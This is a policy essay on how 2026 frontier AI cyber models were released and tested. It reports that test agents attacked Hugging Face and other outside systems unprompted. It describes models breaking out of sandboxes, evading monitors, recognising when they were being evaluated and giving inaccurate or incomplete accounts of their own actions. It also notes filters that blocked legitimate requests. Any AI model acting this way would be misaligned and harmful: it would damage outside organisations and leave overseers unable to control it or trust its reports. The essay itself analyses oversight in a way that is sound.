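A week later Anthropic tried another form of restriction. It said at the launch that it was releasing the same underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards in some areas. When a request to Fable 5 touches on a risky topic, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic acknowledged that its cautious filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

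The timing is a little odd, because Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level. It may have finished such safeguards within the week, or decided that blunt filters were enough for the time being.

This arrangement gets a strong model to the public sooner, but the public model still has the dangerous capabilities, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can use them. An outsider would have to get into a partner's account before trying to jailbreak Mythos Preview.

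An export-control order soon interrupted access to both models, but Anthropic kept the two-level design. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users and invited organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks had stopped legitimate work.

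OpenAI trains separate models for vetted users. Tech-Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as having fewer restrictions rather than being better at hacking across the board. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an updated version reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in one test, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often each completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits:

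| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because Sol's training still led it to refuse. Daybreak Blue is more useful for tasks such as analysing malware or reviewing code. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than four in ten of these requests even from people OpenAI had approved, which explains why researchers complained about that model.

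OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking functions. On 5 November the company introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber initially, because it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

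Google restricted the whole of Gemini 4 Argon, but only briefly. On 30 September it opened the model to a very limited group working on cyber defence, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Developers, businesses and paying subscribers got access two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, while free users still had to wait. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so Argon's first users can't have repaired much in that time. Google had said it would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough, so the delay was probably more useful as a final test than as a head start for defenders.

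### Does a head start help defenders more than attackers?

All three companies justify early access for defenders in much the same way. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Four Flynn, a Google vice president for security and privacy, calls it a "vital adaptation window" in which trusted organisations can harden their systems. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Defenders with early access can find and patch dangerous flaws before attackers have a comparable model.
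2. During that time, attackers can't get hold of the restricted model or of what it has found.
3. No rival soon releases an equally capable model that attackers can use freely.
4. So when attackers do get such a model, they will find fewer flaws to exploit.

A patch helps only if people install it before attackers exploit the flaw, and attackers know where to look once the flaw is public. Mythos wrote an exploit in 31 minutes for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If attackers had that model, an office that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks.

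Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Help Net Security, said that each round of scanning Firefox in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. Fixing every bug that one model can find evidently doesn't protect software against the next model, so defenders would need a head start with every significantly stronger one.

OpenAI's work on Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, suggests that finding flaws and drafting repairs is becoming cheap. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites two somewhat different accounts of this work. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 each, while CyberScoop reported that all the flaws had been patched. The difference matters because a prepared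 patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it.

Keeping attackers out gets harder as a programme grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. Some programmes are already larger than that. Google's Fairwind Program, which gives defenders early access, has more than 650 partners, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

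The companies have taken sensible precautions. Google checks applicants' backgrounds, requires them to track which employees use the models, and forbids them to share or resell access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. OpenAI verifies users' identities and requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but an attacker who steals a list of unpatched flaws could use it without ever accessing the model. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment, so even an honest partner could lose control of one.

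The assumption about rivals is the weakest of the three. AISI found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A developer can therefore end up with a model like Mythos without setting out to build one. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better still, completing the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, according to OpenAI.

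Those rivals ran on OpenAI's servers, behind safeguards. Attackers would gain much more from an open-weight model, because they can remove its refusals. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones in overall capability. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive in early August, though the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter. Anthropic expected a longer wait, predicting on 2 June that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

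If the lag really is about four months, a maintainer who hears of a flaw on the first day and takes the full 90 days to patch it leaves users about a month to install the fix. If six weeks pass before someone confirms the flaw and the 90 days begin, they end after the open model is released.

AISI's measurements allow a rough estimate of how capable attackers' models would be by then. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four months behind the best could handle tasks about 55% as long. Attackers using it would still be behind defenders who had the newest restricted model, but level with anyone who had last scanned their software four months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so the real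 gap may have been larger.

Early access for defenders can still be worthwhile even if attackers catch up quickly, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. It is worthwhile if defenders gain more from the delay than they would from an immediate release to everyone, including attackers. That seems likely for Firefox, because Mozilla repairs its own code and can send updates straight to users. It is much more doubtful for a volunteer project with a long queue of bug reports, or for a hospital whose equipment is hard to update.

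### Who gets protected, and who chooses

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations, roughly one in a thousand of that number, were due to have Mythos Preview after the June expansion. Those without access could be worse off than before if attackers turn from well-protected companies to easier targets.

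Supporters can reply that a town council doesn't need Mythos to benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows. Security vendors can also pass on some of the protection. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI describes giving its models to vendors to build into products that other organisations already use. Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they haven't joined its verification programme. These replies are good for widely used software, but weaker for a council that relies on a program written only for it or can't afford a vendor.

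Many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some independent security researchers later told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2.0% for advanced requests supports their complaint. They can apply for Daybreak Red, but their ability to keep up with attackers would then depend on OpenAI's approval.

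Allied countries have reason to worry too. Every launch partner that Anthropic named in April has its headquarters in the United States. Britain's AISI could test Mythos Preview, but testing a model doesn't fix the flaws in a country's power grid. The June expansion partly corrected this, and people abroad also benefit from repairs to American software. But access from abroad depends on the US government as well as the company. After the export-control order, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. A developer can reasonably begin with partners whose security it can check, but a foreign hospital that passes the same checks shouldn't have to wait longer because of its location.

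In each programme, a private company with products to sell decides who gets protected first. Organisations apply to join Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Claude Security is for Claude Enterprise customers. The companies have published sensible priorities, such as national cyber authorities, critical infrastructure and software that millions of people use, so it would be unfair to assume that sales drive their choices. Somebody has to choose as long as access is limited, and the developer knows best what its model can do. But that knowledge doesn't settle whether a water utility should come before a bank, and outsiders can't see how the developer decides. A company could publish how many applicants it rejects and why, and let an outside body hear their complaints, without giving access to anyone it hasn't vetted.

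## Harm before release: testing, training and internal use

Staged release limits who can use a model, but it doesn't prevent harm the model causes while only its developer has it. In 2026, models still in testing or training got into systems belonging to other companies and at least one government. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the worst attack, so a duty that began at release would not have applied to that model.

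### What happened, and when outsiders found out

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face on 11 and 12 July without being told to, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given impossible tasks, and METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

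The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service, which OpenAI did not name.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the attack the next day, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were behind the attack.

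Two days is quick, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff looked into an alert and let the tests continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company should have responded sooner to some of these signs. An earlier response might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

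In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment, as Axios notes. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

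*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database. The incident took place in June and involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, a long delay for a government that may need to check whether anyone's records have leaked.

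OpenAI found more cases by reviewing about 50 petabytes of its records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In some cases models had only used internet access in ways OpenAI did not intend, and the company said the Hugging Face case was still the most severe it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

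In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

### The pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the model that had led it. The company also stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its two-week training pause in August covered only models intended for deployment, which is a little odd because the model that led the attack had no planned release. The quarantine and the other restrictions dealt with that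 model more directly, though.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alarms. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

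On 20 September an agent reached a public chatbot from an OpenAI training run that should have been offline. OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were active for about eleven days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them. Stopping the run still took much longer than half an hour, which would break the new rule if OpenAI ranked this alert among the most severe.

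On 25 September OpenAI said it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also resumed internal use on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Bonta says the pause lasted only five days. OpenAI seems to be counting from the incident and Bonta from the announcement.

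OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software relies on, so the repairs also protected people outside the company. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company ran the exercise itself, and a route that is harder to exploit may still exist.

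### Is it enough to hold a model back?

OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because internal tests had gone badly. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra was not the model involved in the incident of 20 September.

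OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned launch in a highly competitive market and keeping an agent with known faults away from customers who might have trusted it with their files or email. But the July attack showed that a model can do harm even when customers have no access to it. The agents in that attack also attacked OpenAI itself, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. A tendency to exceed instructions may be especially dangerous inside the developer, because a model there can reach the company's own code and training systems.

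OpenAI reported similar behaviour in another model it was using internally before release. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its restricted environment.

OpenAI continues to refine the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends, and the work could shape later versions of GPT-6. That isn't irresponsible in itself, since more training may be the best way to fix the faults, and no one has reported that GPT-6.1 Astra harmed an outsider. But withholding a model from release can't protect anyone from what happens during further work on it, so the protection has to come from restrictions on the model and from OpenAI's monitoring of its Astra models, which also covers internal use.

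Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved the previous version. The new model was also better at evading the monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. thezvi argues that similar scores then amount to a setback, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

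These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much the new model improved on the one OpenAI shelved. But they suggest that some of the problem remained after seven more weeks of work.

OpenAI took more care over internal use this time. Before letting more staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer's researchers can use that ability long before the public can, so a company that waited until release to deal with it would often be too late.

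### When should responsibility begin?

There are still advantages to starting a developer's responsibility at release. Release is a visible event with a date, whereas training can go on for months and include many experiments that endanger nobody. Release also exposes a model to malicious users and can increase its users from a few thousand staff to many millions. It would make little sense to require a developer to block every jailbreak in a half-trained model that only five engineers can use.

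Those advantages support attaching some duties to release, but others need to begin earlier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that an unreleased model can be more dangerous than the finished product because it may not have completed its safety training. A laboratory studying a dangerous virus owes its neighbours a secure building whether or not it ever sells a vaccine. Similarly, a developer should have containment and monitoring in place before it lets a highly capable model run code, even if it intends to delete the model afterwards. It should also warn outsiders once it has good reason to think a model has got into their systems.

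The companies have partly accepted that they have duties before release. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it requires a safety review before internal use.

Bonta's lawsuit would make OpenAI answer in court for how it conducts its tests. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's unfair competition law, and he calls the July attack the foreseeable result of putting growth ahead of safety, according to TNOnline's *Estado da Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança* (2026). OpenAI replies that every large developer faces these risks and that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem, as Inc. Russia (2026) reports. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures make that a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it is a poor defence of the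 testing because a common danger is easier to foresee, at least after the first disclosures in July.

### Would earlier duties hold back research?

Testing a model's full hacking ability often means switching off its safeguards, which makes the test more dangerous. If a rule made such tests too hard to run, developers would have to delay their models or release them knowing less about them. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A short halt after an attack is reasonable, but a long one would leave everyone knowing less about the next model. OpenAI says its changes have already brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

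OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls of ordinary ChatGPT. Adding those controls to every test would prevent the developer from measuring what the model can do without them, but monitoring mostly does not affect the results unless the model notices it and behaves differently. OpenAI had monitors before July but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

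Monitoring costs money, but without it, some of the burden falls on people who had no say in the experiment. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, according to Bonta's complaint. A rule could also spare most researchers the expense by applying only to very capable models. OpenAI already requires monitoring of its own training and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model trained by a university group would fall far below that threshold.

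### Can anyone check what happens inside a developer?

Outsiders find it harder to examine a company's training than a product they can buy. METR's inquiry into the July attack shows how much they depend on the company's cooperation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate. The earlier training incidents and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

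METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing the concern. But an investigator who depends on future invitations has a reason to be gentle, even if they take no fee.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

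A thorough investigation would need far more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to training data and unfinished models, but Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

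Verification is difficult, but some duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector with access to a developer's logs could establish whether monitoring was running during a test, when an alarm went off, and how long the company took to warn the people affected. Checking these things would have revealed much of what went wrong in July. It is much harder to establish whether training has made a model trustworthy, and that is as true at release as before it.

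## Government testing before release

METR could examine OpenAI's July tests only because OpenAI allowed it to. Federal testers also need a developer's consent, though their access is more settled. Five large developers have signed agreements that let a government centre test their models, and President Trump started a second arrangement, for models with advanced hacking skills, with Executive Order 14409. Neither arrangement lets the testers stop a release.

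### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Officials did not disclose what had changed, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian account of Euronews reporting. Neither announcement included Meta.

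The agreements cover tests before and after release, mainly of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Developers frequently give the testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Testers need versions without safeguards because a refusal reveals very little about what a model can do. With ordinary access, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced hacking requests in the company's test, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them. A tester who saw only the ordinary version might conclude that the model was harmless and badly underestimate what a thief could do with its weights. To check whether the safeguards work, testers also need the version customers will get, which may not exist until shortly before launch.

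Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is probably the most useful addition the government can make to a company's own tests, because the company's biologists usually can't compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST seems to be counting evaluations done after release as well as before it. NIST also did not say how many models or developers the evaluations covered, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. Officials have not named the models, but OpenAI said it gave the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch.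 If that is right, GPT-5.5 must be one of them.

According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The public learns even less now that the centre no longer publishes its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. For most models, the main public account of testing is therefore the developer's own system card.

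### What section 3 of the June order contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models and gives officials until 1 August to build a testing process and design a framework for companies. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA lead this work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

The first task was to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. "Determination" could mean setting the threshold, ruling on individual models, or both. In practice, whoever knows the secret threshold will have to apply it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers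 "as appropriate".

The second task was a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks by government insiders. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access. The stated purpose of choosing partners together is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

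Designation also matters for section 2 of the order, in which Trump told CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order does not require the developer of a covered model to add a safeguard, publish a report or delay a launch. The label mostly identifies models that the government wants to see early and defenders might want to use.

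Section 3 ends with the clause against mandatory licences, permits and advance clearance, which leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Trump also included a standard clause that bars anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. If an official leaked a developer's secrets during testing, the company would have to base its claim on another law or a separate agreement.

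### When the 30 days run

Under the text that the White House published, developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner.

Press accounts often simplify the timing. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, describes the 30 days as the period before the model's public launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes them as the period before the model's release, which most readers would take to mean the same thing. The simplified and full versions give the same date when a developer launches to everyone at once, but the dates can be weeks apart when it starts with partners.

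Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company plans to release it to 50 partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public six weeks later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer asks the government whether Heron is covered |
| 25 January | The NSA's director decides that it is |
| 30 January | Government access can begin, 30 days before the partners get Heron |
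| 1 March | The 50 partners get access |
| 13 March | Government access would begin here if the 30 days ran up to public release |
| 12 April | The public gets access |

Under the order, the government could start testing Heron 72 days before the public launch. In the version commonly reported in the press, 50 organisations would already have been using Heron for 12 days when the testers first saw it. If the testers found that Heron attacked systems without being told to, it could already have attacked systems on a partner's network. Their findings would also come too late to affect the choice of partners.

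The example assumes that the company gives the government the full 30 days. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so giving the government access on 22 February, a week before the company's partners, would still be consistent with the order. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. If the NSA took six weeks to decide on Heron instead of two, the developer would have to postpone its partners' access or shorten the test.

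### From 90 days to 30

The draft order that Trump nearly signed in May was stricter, with a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft would reportedly have made testing mandatory, and officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it in the spring. Trump called off the May signing because, he said, he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation. The order he signed on 2 June had the 30-day window and the clause against licensing.

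With a 90-day window, the testers could have started on Heron on 1 December 2026. Waiting 90 days would have been a serious delay for a company with a finished model. If open-weight models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that waited that long could lose three-quarters of its lead over them before its first partner had access. The developer would lose much less time if the testing took place while it was still finishing the model and its safeguards, but the tested version might then differ a good deal from the one it later released.

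Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had been working with CAISI since 2024, welcomed the signed order. Anthropic called it an important step in strengthening American leadership in AI. OpenAI called it "an important step forward" but wanted the government to make CAISI testing mandatory for the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

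### The framework nobody has published

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the framework's contents. The government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not classified. The government has kept it private anyway. According to tportal, an official told Axios that the government doesn't have to publish a document just because it is unclassified.

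OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft of the framework. The day after the official's confirmation, the White House held a meeting to brief companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the largest developers had not seen the details before that meeting, so the draft may have left out some details or the final version may have changed. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, in which case it may have changed little for companies that already worked with CAISI. The official said the government was working with many more companies than the best-known three, but did not name them.

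A developer outside that group has a harder time deciding whether to take part in the scheme, because it might not have read the terms and might learn the threshold only by submitting a model.

The framework was still unpublished in September, and the White House did not answer CBS News' repeated requests for comment. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so it is impossible to compile a full list of the models reviewed. Two companies have spoken publicly about particular models.

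OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". It is unclear how long the government had the model before its release. If agencies got access only after OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August, they had 27 days, three fewer than the full 30, but they may have started earlier under OpenAI's agreement with CAISI.

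Google, the other company, said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* connects this to the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. But Google was giving the model to vetted cyber defenders at the same time. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google was still arranging the government's access while a small group was testing Argon, and that wider release would follow once both had finished. If that is accurate, the government did not get Argon 30 days before the other partners, and Google's timing was closer to the version of the rule found in the press. However, the government may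 have had some access before the announcement.

Neither company has said whether the NSA designated its model as covered. Astra probably met the NSA's threshold, since OpenAI had rated it Critical for hacking. But the NSA's threshold is secret and separate from OpenAI's, so only people with access to it can compare the two. Other developers may well have submitted models without announcing it.

### A model that is dangerous in biology

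Suppose another imaginary model, Wren, is poor at hacking but can help a trained chemist or biologist make a weapon. Wren falls outside the NSA's threshold, and the tests under the August framework also assess only hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

CAISI could still examine Wren if its developer had signed an agreement, but without one the developer could release Wren with no federal testing. The danger is worth taking seriously because Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

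Hacking can sensibly be treated differently because partners given early access to a hacking model can use it to repair flaws, while a partner given Wren could not make a vaccine in 30 days. Giving Wren to selected outsiders would do much less good and might spread dangerous knowledge. That is a good reason not to give partners early access in biology, but it doesn't explain why the government shouldn't have its own 30 days with the model. Government scientists could use the time to tell the developer which answers its filters have to block.

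In practice, the gap may be smaller for general-purpose models, since a model that is very good at biology will often be good at programming too. It is larger for a model built mainly for laboratory work.

### A developer that declines

If Heron's developer refuses to take part in testing before release, it can still launch the model whenever it likes, and the public might never learn that it refused. CAISI could test the model after launch, as it has done with Chinese models, but by then attackers could be using it too.

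A large developer considering whether to refuse a test would also have noticed how much else the government could do to it. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved when Trump signed the June order. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models. Neither measure was a penalty for refusing a test, and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024. The Decoder doubts for similar reasons that cooperation is entirely willing.

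This pressure is strongest on companies that sell to the government or its contractors. A new company that sells to neither has less reason to join, and a foreign developer has even less. The scheme is therefore likely to miss some of the developers the government knows least about, though for now the most capable American models mostly come from companies that already cooperate.

### A test that finds something serious

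The hardest case for a voluntary scheme is when everyone cooperates and the testers find a serious danger. Suppose they find on 20 February that Heron can take over the control systems of a common type of water plant, and that a simple jailbreak gets past its safeguards. They tell the developer. A responsible company would delay access and fix the safeguards, and it might ask the government to help it warn the water plants. It would also have good commercial reasons to do this, since it could hardly claim ignorance after an attack.

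If the company thinks the testers are exaggerating and releases Heron on 1 March anyway, Section 3 gives officials no way to stop it. They can keep arguing with the company or appeal to its board. They could try to warn the public, but the details may be classified, and a vague warning might only encourage attackers to try Heron. They could also refuse to buy the model for federal agencies, but that wouldn't protect the water plants.

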